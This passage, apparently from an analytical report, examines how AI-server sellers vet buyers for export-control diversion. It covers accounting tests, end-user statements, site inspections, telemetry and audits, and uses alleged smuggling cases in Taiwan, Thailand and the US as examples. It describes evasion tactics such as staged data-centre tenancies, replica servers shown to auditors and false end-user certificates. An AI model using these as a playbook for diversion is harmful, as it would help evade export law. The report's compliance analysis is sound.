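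The quantities in another pair of entries match exactly. The Straits Times lists a $445 million Apex agreement for 2,248 computing modules and a $547 million order from Aivres for 2,248 servers with H200 chips. The article doesn't connect them, and the match could be a coincidence, but a supplier with both documents could have guessed which customer the servers were for.

Reuters could not establish which transactions went through, who used the equipment or whether anyone obtained the licences that some of the deals may have needed. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* notes that the records don't show that any hardware went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba has said that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. According to Mint, Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing across Southeast Asia.

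Large prepayments are normal in the business. Bitdeer AI says in a press release that it aims to have customers pay more than half of a project's capital cost in advance. A neocloud that can't borrow cheaply has few better ways to fund chip purchases than customer prepayments. A seller that treated every prepayment as a red flag would question much of the industry.

The size of the payment and the payer's headquarters matter more. BIS maintains that its 2023 ownership rule covers a sale in which a company from a D:5 country, such as China, is the indirect purchaser. A customer that puts up the full price of the servers and reserves them for three years looks rather like a purchaser. But Apex's deposits were refundable, and Megaspeed would have owned the servers and kept them after the agreement ended in March 2028. BIS hasn't said what share of the price a tenant can pay before it counts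 as a purchaser. Until it does, a seller that learns a Chinese-owned customer is paying for most of an order would be wise to ask BIS before shipping.

In these records Aivres was the direct seller, so it was first responsible for asking about the money. Nvidia would have seen only an order from an established partner.

### A whisky importer and a $120 million letter of intent

Agencia Comercial Spirits, a whisky importer in Taiwan, is listed on Nasdaq, so anyone can try this kind of check on it. In February 2026 it announced that it might lease about 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip from RiCloud AI, the Chinese-owned Nvidia partner in San Jose, for an estimated $120 million (Agencia Comercial Spirits, 2026). That is about 197 times its net income for 2025, which was $609,380 according to Equibles' *AGCC · Agencia Comercial Spirits Ltd. · Financials*, based on the company's regulatory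 filings.

Agencia's announcement describes a "generally nonbinding" letter of intent for the lease, signed on 15 January, though Outlook India, citing CBS News, described the lease as an agreement. The letter provided for a $3.5 million deposit, refundable if the two companies didn't sign a lease. They may have signed one later, but Agencia's announcements in May and July concern other contracts.

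RiCloud couldn't have worked out the figure of 197 when it signed, because Agencia didn't file its 2025 accounts until 30 April 2026. In January the latest full-year accounts were for 2024, when Agencia earned $779,280 on revenue of $2.5 million, so the lease was about 154 times its income. Either figure is alarming for a lender, but income is a harsh test for a company entering a new business, and CoreWeave, which lost money in 2024, would have failed it too. The balance sheet is a fairer guide. At the end of 2025 Agencia had total assets of $28.2 million and equity (assets minus debts) of $9.9 million, according to edgar.tools, and the deposit alone was more than a third of that equity.

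The accounts also contain a few things that a supplier would want to ask about:

- All of Agencia's 2025 revenue came from selling goods, so it had not yet earned anything from computing.
- It reported a profit, but its operations used up $7.5 million of cash. This often means that customers haven't paid yet or that stock has built up.
- Revenue more than doubled to $6.2 million. Nearly half came under the label "MOP", the code for Macau's currency and presumably Macau itself, where it had reported no sales the year before.

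A whisky importer may well do good business in a city full of casinos, and fast-growing companies often run short of cash. These are reasons to ask for the customers' names.

The plan depends on outside money. In May Agencia Comercial Spirits (2026) announced a five-year contract to supply computing to an unnamed customer in "digital financial services", worth up to about $374.4 million. That averages $6.2 million a month, about what the whole company took in during 2025. In July Agencia Comercial Spirits (2026) announced a construction contract of $40 million to $50 million for a data centre in Indonesia and another of about $10.1 million for network equipment. If the customer pays in full, its fees would cover the lease, the building and the network about twice over, before electricity, staff and interest. The whisky business could not cover those costs without the customer.

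Agencia warned investors not to treat the $374.4 million as guaranteed revenue, since it depends on deployment, usage and the customer's acceptance. A seller should be at least as cautious and ask who the customer is, whether it can afford $75 million a year, and why a financial services company needs that much AI computing.

Agencia could also sell shares. Its market value was about $342 million in early October 2026, but on 2 October investors traded only 1,290 of its shares, worth about $19,000. Raising $120 million would almost certainly take a large private investor, and the seller would want to know who that was.

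A supplier would also want to know about the people on each side of a deal. Agencia Comercial Spirits (2025) appointed Li Qiang as its chairman in December 2025. According to the biography it published, he was also head of data centres at RiCloud and had helped bring about RiCloud's partnership with Nvidia. He also chairs RiCloud's Chinese parent. Agencia and RiCloud signed their letter five weeks after his appointment, and the announcement doesn't mention that he held posts at both companies.

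This may have an ordinary explanation, since a whisky company entering the data-centre business would hire somebody who knows it, and that person would probably bring a supplier along. But if RiCloud showed the letter to its own suppliers as evidence of demand for 300 servers, they should give it little weight, because connected companies can arrange a contract much more easily than strangers can. Accounting rules generally require companies to disclose such dealings in a note to their accounts, so that note is one of the first places to look.

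### What the seller's own accounts require

Apart from any export checks, a seller has to check a few things about every buyer because accounting rules determine when it can record a sale. Under ASC 606, the standard American companies follow, a seller can record revenue only when it has an enforceable contract, judges it probable that it will collect substantially all the money due, and has transferred control of the goods to the customer.

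| Test | How a server maker usually meets it | What it can leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A real contract | A signed order with goods, price and payment terms | Whether the buyer has any customers |
| Payment is probable | A credit report, a deposit or full payment | Who supplied the money |
| Control has passed | Shipping papers, transfer of title, the buyer's acceptance | Where the goods go next |

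If a company formed three months ago orders $10 million of servers and wires the full price before delivery, the server maker first records the $10 million as a liability, because it owes the buyer either servers or a refund. When the servers ship and title passes, the liability becomes revenue. The server maker doesn't have to estimate the chance of payment because it already has the money. An auditor would match the bank statement to the invoice and the shipping papers and check nothing more about the sale.

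If an honest start-up asked for 60 days to pay, the credit department would want its accounts, its bank's opinion and perhaps a guarantee from its investors. The accounting check is therefore strictest with buyers who are short of money, and a front company with a rich backer may not be short of money.

An illegal sale might in principle fail the first test, because the contract must be enforceable and a court may refuse to enforce one that breaks export law. But the accountants would learn of the problem only if the export staff told them. An auditor who noticed that an unconnected company had paid the invoice might well ask about it, but auditors check only a sample of invoices and may never pick that one.

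When a maker sells through a distributor, the distributor is normally the customer for accounting purposes. The maker needs a contract with the distributor, has to expect the distributor to pay, and books the sale when control of the goods passes to it. None of these tests involves the final buyer, as the Taiwan case illustrated.

Goods on consignment are an exception. If the distributor doesn't have to pay until it resells the servers and can return them before then, the maker still controls them and can't book revenue until the resale. The maker's accountants then need to know when each resale took place, and could ask who the buyer was. Makers have little reason to want this arrangement, because it delays their revenue and leaves them with the risk of unsold stock.

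In August 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Supermicro had booked revenue too early over at least three years. It had counted revenue from goods in warehouses that had not yet reached customers, goods shipped before customers authorised delivery, and goods it had assembled wrongly. Supermicro paid a $17.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Its former finance chief, Howard Hideshima, also settled. The SEC did not accuse Liang, the chief executive, of misconduct, but he had to repay the company $2.1 million in profits he had made on its shares.

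The case concerned the timing of sales under the rules that ASC 606 replaced, not whether the customers were real. It is relevant here because, according to the SEC, executives pushed staff to maximise revenue at the end of each quarter without adequate controls. A salesperson who will ship a server early under that pressure is unlikely to hold one back because the customer looks odd. Supermicro's 2026 internal investigation dealt with exports instead.

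The accounting test also ends at delivery. If customs officers find the servers in Shenzhen a year later, the seller may owe a fine, but it wouldn't normally take the sale out of its revenue.

### Nvidia's sales by country

Nvidia's sales figures for each country depend heavily on whom it counts as the customer. By billing address, the method it dropped in November 2025, almost half of its 2024 sales went to the United States, 18% to Singapore and 13% to China, according to Outlook India. Sorting by headquarters moved $7.9 billion to China, about 6% of that year's revenue of roughly $130 billion, and raised China's share to about 19%.

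The two methods give different answers for some orders and the same answer for others.

| Order | Country by billing address | Country by headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary buys from Nvidia | Singapore | China |
| The same subsidiary buys from a Taiwanese server maker, which buys from Nvidia | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| RiCloud AI buys in San Jose | United States | United States |

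The $7.9 billion consists of orders like the first one. It doesn't measure illegal sales, because Nvidia also sold products that Chinese companies could lawfully buy, and Nvidia cautions, according to IBTimes UK, that the headquarters, end user and shipping destination may all differ. To produce the figure, Nvidia's finance staff had to work out which customers with addresses elsewhere had their headquarters in China. An export department needs the same list to apply the ownership rule, and it would be odd if the two departments didn't share it.

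Neither method catches the second order, which is the harder one. According to Outlook India, CBS News argued that the new method could make chips harder to trace. The argument has some merit, because the old figures at least showed that a lot of money was passing through Singapore. The new figures are closer to the export rules, which depend on ownership, but they don't cover anyone beyond the company Nvidia invoices.

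Companies headquartered in the United States accounted for 69% of Nvidia's sales in 2025, and those headquartered in China for 9%. In May 2026 the short seller Culper Research, which profits if Nvidia's share price falls, alleged that China was behind more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 fiscal year, partly through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Warren quoted the allegation in her letter. Both numbers could be roughly right, because Nvidia sorts sales by where its direct customers are headquartered, while Culper tried to estimate where the demand came from. Settling the question would require the names of the final buyers, some of which Nvidia may have to get from its partners.

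### When the supplier provides the money

A supplier that finances a buyer has good reason to read the buyer's accounts and usually has the right to. In vendor finance, the seller lends the buyer part of the price, guarantees its debts or takes a share of what the equipment earns. Lenders typically ask for accounts every quarter and a claim on the servers if the buyer defaults. They may also forbid the buyer to move the servers, so that they can be found and repossessed. A supplier that takes a share of rental income can learn more, because it may need to know what each customer paid.

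So vendor finance could fill most of the gaps that prepayment leaves, even after delivery. But the supplier profits from approving the buyer. If it lends a neocloud $80 million towards a $100 million order and judges repayment probable, it can generally record the whole $100 million as revenue once the buyer takes control of the hardware. A supplier that rejects the buyer loses the sale immediately, whereas any loss from approving a bad buyer comes only when that buyer defaults, perhaps years later.

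Lucent, a large American maker of telephone equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecoms company that bought equipment and services from it. Lucent kept selling to Winstar even though, as a lender, it had access to Winstar's finances throughout. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001.

A buyer funded by a chip supplier can still have good evidence that its business is real. The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed AI firm Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre* (2026) reports that Firmus, an Australian company, agreed in September 2026 to supply OpenAI with computing from Malaysia for several years. Any seller can call OpenAI to confirm the deal. Outsiders have no similar way to check Agencia's unnamed financial customer. But a server maker that accepted Firmus because Nvidia backed it would be relying on a company that earns money when Firmus buys chips.

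The buyers who accept a supplier's financing, and the scrutiny that comes with it, are mostly short of money, so the supplier may know least about the buyers who pay in full.

Nvidia's auditors also get involved when Nvidia promises to rent capacity from neoclouds. Under ASC 606, a seller that pays its own customer must deduct the payment from its revenue unless it can show that it is getting something separate in return at a fair price. The auditors therefore have reason to look closely at what the neocloud provides to Nvidia, but much less reason to look at who rents the rest of its capacity. Nvidia's commitment lapses if the neocloud finds a customer willing to pay more. That saves Nvidia money, but how the export rules apply may then depend on who that customer is.

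## Checking the declared use and inspecting the site before delivery

A seller can learn from a buyer's accounts and bankers what the company has done so far, but it also needs to know what will happen to the servers after delivery. It asks the buyer to declare the intended use in writing, considers whether that use makes sense for that kind of company, and for larger orders may inspect the site where the servers will run. In September 2025 a buyer in Taiwan got through this process with an order for 130 servers, and prosecutors there say that 74 ended up in China.

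### What the buyer signs

In an end-user statement, the buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what. The signer should be someone who can answer for the company that will run the servers, usually a director or general manager, even when a distributor places the order. BIS advises sellers to ask for one before doing any business with a customer, American or foreign. Besides the names, addresses and parent companies, it suggests that the customer promise:

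- not to send the chips to military-intelligence users or into work on weapons of mass destruction
- not to let companies with headquarters in D:5 countries train AI models on them, if the customer rents out computing power
- to follow the EAR and pass the same requirements on to its own customers.

The buyer's declarations are promises about the future, and even an honest signer can break them later. A neocloud that loses its main customer a year after delivery may sell its machines to whoever will take them. The seller also cannot tell an honest promise from a false one by reading it, since either would come from the buyer, who has the most to gain from the sale.

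A buyer's statement of intended use is more useful when the form asks for facts the seller can check, such as a street address, the number of racks or the landlord's name. The seller can't check general promises or a phrase like "commercial AI services".

### What a false statement costs the signer

A false statement can put the signer in prison, though the charges differ by country. In the United States, each violation of the main export-control statute carries up to 20 years, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Smuggling carries up to 10 years per count.

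In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who the final users would be, in deals worth about $390 million (Lim, 2025, *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*). Lim does not mention any supplier raising the alarm.

Taiwan's prosecutors used charges of forgery and breach of trust. Taiwan has not yet aligned its rules with the American ones, so it relies on other local laws to prosecute suspected smugglers, according to *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The signed statement is therefore useful even where American export rules are not local law, because prosecutors can still prosecute someone for lying to the seller and use the statement as evidence.

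The threat of punishment may be too small to deter false statements. In the Taiwan case, prosecutors asked for three years in prison for the general manager accused of signing one. They put the proceeds from the 74 servers at about $21.2 million after the cost of the goods, according to *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. That is about $287,000 a server. The company's owner has not faced a court because the authorities are still looking for him.

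### Two certificates and an "odd" email

In March 2026, US prosecutors in Georgia accused Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of conspiring to send AI servers to China through Thailand. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes how the alleged scheme failed in enough detail to show which questions mattered.

In October 2023 English, claiming to act for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China or any other country with heightened restrictions, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

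That month, while emailing the seller about a coming compliance review, English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the thread. The seller pointed out that it could not sell to companies headquartered in China, where Zheng's company was based, and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In early February the chipmaker did its own review and could not verify the end user in Thailand. The sale never went through.

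The seller's own question probably didn't stop the order by itself. The Justice Department doesn't give a reason for the collapse, but the order was still under review after the seller objected, and the last event the department describes before the collapse is the chipmaker's failed attempt to find the end user. The seller's doubts may have prompted that attempt, in which case both helped stop the order.

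Despite the seller's doubts, English tried to order another 500 servers from it in April 2024, this time on behalf of a second Thai company. He signed another certificate naming that company as the end user. This order also failed, but the Justice Department does not say why. By then the seller had good reason to refuse him immediately, and it may have done so.

Text messages quoted by prosecutors suggest that someone had asked about operating history before this. In June 2023 Kelly told English that "they" needed more details about his company, its customers and its revenue. English allegedly replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier. If "they" were a supplier, it asked the right questions but received false answers. The chipmaker did better by going to Thailand, or at least trying to, instead of asking English for more documents. The three men have been charged but are presumed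 innocent.

### Does the order fit the business?

The next check compares the buyer's line of business with what it has ordered. The seller finds out what the company does, preferably from something the company didn't write for this sale, such as an old version of its website or the activity it declared to the company register. The seller then estimates how much computing such a business would use. A hospital group that wants to run its own medical-imaging software might need two eight-chip servers. If it orders 200, the seller should ask whether it is buying the rest for someone else.

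An indictment unsealed in November 2025 accuses four people of using Janford Realtor, LLC, a company in Tampa, Florida, to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company's name alone should have prompted the question of why a realtor needed AI chips. The Justice Department says Janford had never taken part in a property deal. The defendants allegedly lied about where the chips were going and received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

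Two shipments with 400 Nvidia A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, which contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips, and 50 H200 chips. No seller is known to have caught any of these shipments.

One likely reason is that one of the alleged suppliers was part of the scheme. Prosecutors charged Brian Raymond, whose Alabama company supplied chips to the group. They describe the company as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). A seller who already knows the buyer's plans has no reason to ask about them. But the group also bought from at least one other American company, and neither account covers what that company asked.

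Geography may have played a part as well, since a seller in Alabama may never pass an order from Tampa to its export staff.

Checking the declared use works least well for neoclouds, the buyers that sellers most need to check. A company that says it will rent out the chips can justify an order of any size, so the seller also has to ask who will rent them.

It is normal for a server trader to order 130 servers, but much less normal for it to declare that it will keep and run them all itself. Tom's Hardware and Lianhe Zaobao describe the buyer in the Taiwan case as a company that trades servers, while NDTV Profit calls it an infrastructure provider. Whether the order looked strange to the sellers could have depended on how they had classified the buyer.

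### What an inspector looks for

Before a site visit, the seller can ask the data centre for a written attestation. BIS recommends that it state that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the site can run the type of server ordered. BIS also considers a visit by the supplier or an independent certified auditor good practice.

The attestation is useful because someone other than the buyer signs it. But the data centre operator wants the buyer's rent, and BIS's wording covers the type of server but not the number. An operator with room for five servers of the right kind could truthfully sign for a customer ordering 130. A careful seller would add the quantity to the form, along with the power the operator has reserved for this tenant.

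The quantity matters because AI servers use a lot of electricity. Assuming one eight-chip B300 server draws 14 kilowatts, 130 of them draw 1,820 kilowatts, or about 1.8 megawatts. If the true figure per server is 2 kilowatts higher or lower, the total is still between 1.6 and 2.1 megawatts. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which the building has to remove. If cooling and other losses add 30% to 50%, the order needs about 2.4 to 2.7 megawatts in total.

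| What to check | What 130 B300 servers need | What the inspector can ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 1.8 megawatts for the servers alone | The buyer's power contract, in kilowatts |
| Cooling | Equipment that removes 1.8 megawatts of heat | The design limits of the room and of each rack |
| Racks | 65, if each can supply 30 kilowatts and so hold two servers | A floor plan with the buyer's racks marked on it |
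| Network | Fast links between servers, and outside lines for remote users | The contract with a telecoms carrier |
| Right to the space | A lease for all of the above | The signed lease, confirmed by the data centre's contracts office |

Many ordinary data halls were built for racks that draw 10 kilowatts or less, which isn't enough to power a single B300 server. A visitor who counts empty racks could therefore conclude that a site has plenty of room for an order it can't run.

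The visitor also needs to distinguish the site's capacity from the buyer's share of it. A large data centre may have 20 megawatts, of which the buyer has rented 0.1 megawatts. A visit gives good evidence of the site's total capacity but almost none of the buyer's share, for which the visitor needs the contract. Inspecting before delivery has the advantage that there is no hardware yet to fake. US prosecutors allege that people in another case showed auditors replica servers after the real ones had gone.

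BIS singles out for additional scrutiny data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers. Ten megawatts can power about 714 eight-chip B300 servers at 14 kilowatts each, or about 5,700 chips. BIS's wording leaves slightly open whether the 10 megawatts also has to cover cooling. If it does, the number falls to around 500 servers.

The threshold concerns AI training for Chinese companies, not diversion. Diverted servers need no power at the declared address, so a site is suspicious if it is too small for the servers ordered. The order for 130 servers was less than a fifth of the threshold.

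### When the site isn't ready

A rule that the site must be able to run the whole order on the day of purchase would flag many honest neoclouds. Servers take months to arrive, so these companies may order them before their data halls have power.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, repeatedly said that Nvidia gave priority to customers with enough infrastructure to use its products immediately. But Bloomberg asked about cases in which Nvidia had approved sales to companies that allegedly lacked space for the hardware and then diverted it. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America" and not a red flag, according to NDTV Profit.

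Nvidia's point about growth plans is reasonable in general but less persuasive as an answer to BIS, which lists a data centre that can't confirm its power, cooling or space as a red flag, with no exception for companies that are still growing. But a company that really is building a data hall can answer the seller's questions with a construction contract, a grid connection date and the name of its electricity supplier.

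The seller can also match deliveries to the site's power capacity. If 300 kilowatts will be available in March and the rest in September, it can ship about 20 servers in March and hold the others back. An honest buyer loses little, since it couldn't have powered the others before September anyway.

### Flying Tiger Tech and the 130 servers

The Taipei Times (2026) reported that nine people were indicted in Keelung in August 2026, eight over the exports and one over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. The account below is the prosecutors' version, and most of it comes from *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, a report on the indictment by the Taiwanese news site UDN.

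The buyer was Flying Tiger Tech. In February 2025 its owner and its general manager, both surnamed Chen, allegedly arranged with others to control a company in Japan so they could later re-export servers through it. Flying Tiger got onto Nvidia's approved list, and then heard from a man who wanted to buy AI servers, although the terms of the sale prohibited reselling them.

From July 2025 the two allegedly worked with people inside the companies that were supposed to be checking them. A senior sales manager at Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary, surnamed Lin, told them how the review worked so they could prepare their papers. Lin also asked a manager at Nvidia Taiwan, surnamed Chang, for a quota of servers. The general manager of Albatron, the listed distributor, arranged for Albatron to place and finance the order.

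On 8 September 2025 Flying Tiger's general manager filled in Supermicro's statement. He named Flying Tiger as the end user and Taiwan as the country of installation, and declared that the servers would not go to anyone under US sanctions. He listed the site as a data centre run by Chief Telecom, an established operator.

Two days later, Chang, Lin, the Albatron manager, Flying Tiger's owner and another trader went to the site for the inspection with staff from Nvidia Taiwan and Supermicro who allegedly knew nothing of the plan. A project manager at Chief Telecom is accused of helping to make Flying Tiger look like a working tenant. Flying Tiger had no lease to show, only a price quotation from Chief Telecom, and the area it was supposed to be renting could not have run 130 servers.

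Supermicro approved the sale in three batches of 2, 64 and 64 servers. After the first two arrived, the original customer couldn't pay. UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* reports that Flying Tiger feared losing its place on the approved list if it didn't complete the order, so it found buyers in China through Albatron. If that is right, the list meant to keep servers out of China gave Flying Tiger a reason to complete an order it couldn't fund.

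A second Supermicro sales manager, surnamed Wang, checked the company's internal system for a friend with a Chinese customer, saw that Albatron had stock and realized what was happening. Prosecutors say Wang demanded a share instead of reporting it. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the two Supermicro managers received bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000.

| Servers | Alleged route |
|---|---|
| 16 | Taiwan to China, January 2026 |
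| 50 | Taiwan to Indonesia to China, January and February 2026 |
| 8 | Taiwan to Japan to Hong Kong to China, by April 2026 |
| 56 | Declared for Japan, but stopped in Taiwan |

Customs officers noticed a problem with the last shipment and asked for an export permit for strategic goods. The man handling the exports allegedly applied for one with false documents, and the case came out before the trade agency had decided on the application. UDN's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤* reported that the coast guard had meanwhile come across the server exports during a drug-smuggling investigation.

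### What the accused and the companies answer

Nvidia disputes the charges against Chang and told Bloomberg that a thorough investigation had found no sign that its employee knew of the alleged diversion by people at other companies. At a hearing in October, Chang said that prosecutors had misunderstood the job, that there were set procedures and that many decisions were not Chang's alone, according to UDN. Prosecutors consider Chang the central figure in the case and want the maximum sentence of five years. They allege that Chang hid Flying Tiger's lack of funds and the fact that the money came from a Chinese company.

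The two positions are somewhat closer than they sound. Someone could approve a weak file to complete a sale without knowing that the servers would go to China. That would be a serious inspection failure but perhaps a different offence, and the court will have to decide what Chang knew.

The project manager from Chief Telecom also denies wrongdoing. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* reported that at a November hearing he compared his company to a landlord and said customers in the industry often move their servers. That is a fair description of how data centres normally work, and few landlords check what their tenants take out. But the comparison doesn't address the prosecutors' accusation that he helped stage a tenancy before the servers arrived.

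Albatron's general manager has confessed and cooperated, and prosecutors have asked the court for leniency. Neither Nvidia nor Supermicro is accused as a company. Supermicro again credited the arrests to its own cooperation, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). That cooperation could have helped even though the coast guard's lucky find started the investigation.

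### Why none of the checks stopped the sale

Comparing the power Flying Tiger had rented with the power its order needed should have stopped the sale. The seller could have done this with one multiplication and one document. The order needed about 1.8 megawatts, and Flying Tiger had none under contract. It had only a quotation, which is an offer and not a lease. Even a visitor who couldn't judge a cooling system could have noticed that nobody had signed the lease.

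Accounts differ on how much the honest visitors could have noticed. Tom's Hardware, following Digitimes, reported that the site lacked the racks, power and bandwidth for the order and that no one spoke up. UDN and TNW's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) report that the visitors were misled about how much space Flying Tiger had rented. Both could be true, because Chief Telecom's data centre was in operation and an engineer walking through it would have seen a working site. The engineer would have had to ask for the contract to learn that Flying Tiger had rented little or none of it.

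Prosecutors allege that Chang knew the document was only a quotation and kept this from Nvidia's reviewers. Chang also allegedly asked Nvidia to approve the sale before the review was finished, UDN reported. If so, the colleagues best placed to explain the problem to the reviewers hid it from them.

Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary, Nvidia's Taiwan branch, Supermicro itself and Nvidia all had to approve the sale. None of the published accounts mentions a second visit or a separate call to Chief Telecom, so all four approvals may have rested on one afternoon's inspection and the reports from it. An error in those reports would probably have misled all four approvers. A call to Chief Telecom's contracts office by an employee in another country with no bonus at stake might have been a better check than the last two approvals.

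Each seller also had some reason to think the other was responsible for the checks. After the first arrests, Huang said that Nvidia was "rigorous" in explaining export rules to its partners, and called on Supermicro to improve its checks. According to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*, Nvidia has also said that it mostly sells to well-known partners, such as server makers, who help it ensure that sales comply. But Nvidia's own staff were at the site, so the company can't easily treat the inspection as Supermicro's job.

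The other checks were weaker or came too early. Flying Tiger's place on the approved list reflected Nvidia's earlier review of the company, which did not cover this order. Albatron's money hid the source of the funds. There is no report that anyone asked the obvious question of why a server trader would keep 130 servers for itself.

The delivery schedule also gave the sellers a second opportunity to check. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the batches were delivered in January and March 2026. All 66 servers from the first batch had left Taiwan by the end of February. If Nvidia or Supermicro had asked to see them running before releasing the last 64, there would have been none at Chief Telecom.

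## Checking again after delivery

After delivery, the seller can check what a young company is doing with its servers instead of relying on its plans. Within a few months the servers should be running in a data centre and doing work for customers. The data centre will have bills for space and electricity, and the customers will have invoices. A front company could write a business plan in a week, but to produce these records it would have to spend money every month and have working servers to draw the power.

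A check after delivery can limit the loss to one batch if the seller holds the next batch until it has seen the last one working, though it can't bring back servers that have already shipped. This gives the seller some power over a growing neocloud, which will nearly always want more chips, but very little over a buyer that places a single large order.

### Visits by the maker and by BIS

A server maker has the serial number of every machine it has shipped, so an audit can start from that list. The weakest kind of audit counts boxes in a warehouse and reads the labels. It is better to see the servers running in racks, and better still to use software on some of them to read the serial numbers of the server and the chips inside. The maker can then compare those numbers with its factory records.

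The auditor doesn't have to check every machine. In one afternoon, an auditor would learn more by seeing 30 randomly chosen servers running than by counting 2,000 boxes. Suppose a buyer has taken 2,000 servers and sent 200 of them abroad. If the auditor picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines running, the chance of missing all 200 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If half the servers have gone, checking ten gives about a one in a thousand chance of missing them all.

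BIS makes its own visits, called post-shipment verifications, in which an official goes to the declared end user and checks whether the goods are there. The official earns nothing from the sale, and anyone who lies during the visit risks a separate criminal charge. But BIS has few officers abroad. If BIS can't verify a company, it can add it to its Unverified List, which makes later exports to that company harder.

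### Repair records

When a server breaks and someone asks for a part, the maker learns where the server is. If a server sold to a company in Thailand needs a new power supply in another country, the serial number on the request is enough for the maker to ask how it got there. Nvidia told CRN that it provides no service or support for diverted systems (*Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*). That makes smuggled servers less useful, but it also gives their owners good reason not to call Nvidia.

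A seller can check whether a buyer makes fewer repair claims than expected. If 3% of servers need a part each year (an invented figure), a buyer with 2,000 servers should make about 60 claims a year. A buyer that makes none may keep its own spares or use an outside repair firm, but its servers may also still be in their boxes or in another country. The check costs almost nothing because the server maker already has the records, but someone has to look for missing claims, which a service desk has no reason to do.

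### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia's tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, could replace some of these visits with continuous readings. In December 2025, Nvidia described the software as a program that customers install on their own servers to send readings to a service Nvidia hosts. The readings cover power use, temperature, errors, software settings and how busy each chip is. Nvidia said the program could not change how the chips run.

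Reuters reported at the time that the software could also estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds of the request is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Bangkok can't be in China, because the nearest part of the Chinese border is about 800 kilometres from the city. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a congested network also causes delay.

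Nvidia requires neoclouds outside the United States to enrol, but this requirement seems to leave out American neoclouds and companies that buy chips for their own use. A front company that claimed to be a manufacturer might therefore never have to enrol.

The readings also don't show who is renting the chip. A chip in Malaysia that is busy all night looks the same in the readings whether the renter is a local bank or a company in Shanghai, and the November 2026 rule depends on that difference. When a server sends no readings, Nvidia can't tell whether it is switched off, broken, waiting for its data hall to be ready, or gone. The customer also controls the machine that runs the program, so Nvidia needs a way to confirm that a reading came from the chip in question.

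The count of reporting machines is still useful. If a buyer has received 2,000 servers and only 300 are reporting after six months, the seller knows it has to ask about the other 1,700. Replica servers, which have no working chips, would not report.

### Company-1

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send Supermicro servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many went from the United States through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly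 repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that Company-1 is OBON, a company in Bangkok, and that some of the servers went to Alibaba. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

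Neither the Department of Justice nor Bloomberg gives Company-1's date of incorporation, so it is unclear whether the age test would have flagged it. Its growth is better documented. CRN reported that it brought Supermicro $99.7 million in the quarter that ended in June 2024 and was Supermicro's 11th most profitable customer. Between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China through Company-1, about five times what it had bought in that whole quarter. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from this customer.

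Supermicro's compliance team did notice. The table combines Bloomberg's account with *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). The last column gives the prosecutors' allegations.

| Date | What Supermicro or BIS did | What was allegedly happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Supermicro began an audit and paused shipments because orders had risen so fast | Chang arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor |
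| April 2025 | The compliance team paused shipments again, but soon lifted the hold | Liaw had been urging faster deliveries before new US limits due in May |
| August 2025 | Supermicro did a second, stricter audit | Sun and Chang staged replicas, and the count came to 2,107 units in three warehouses |
| Days later | BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1 | Liaw was placing new orders |
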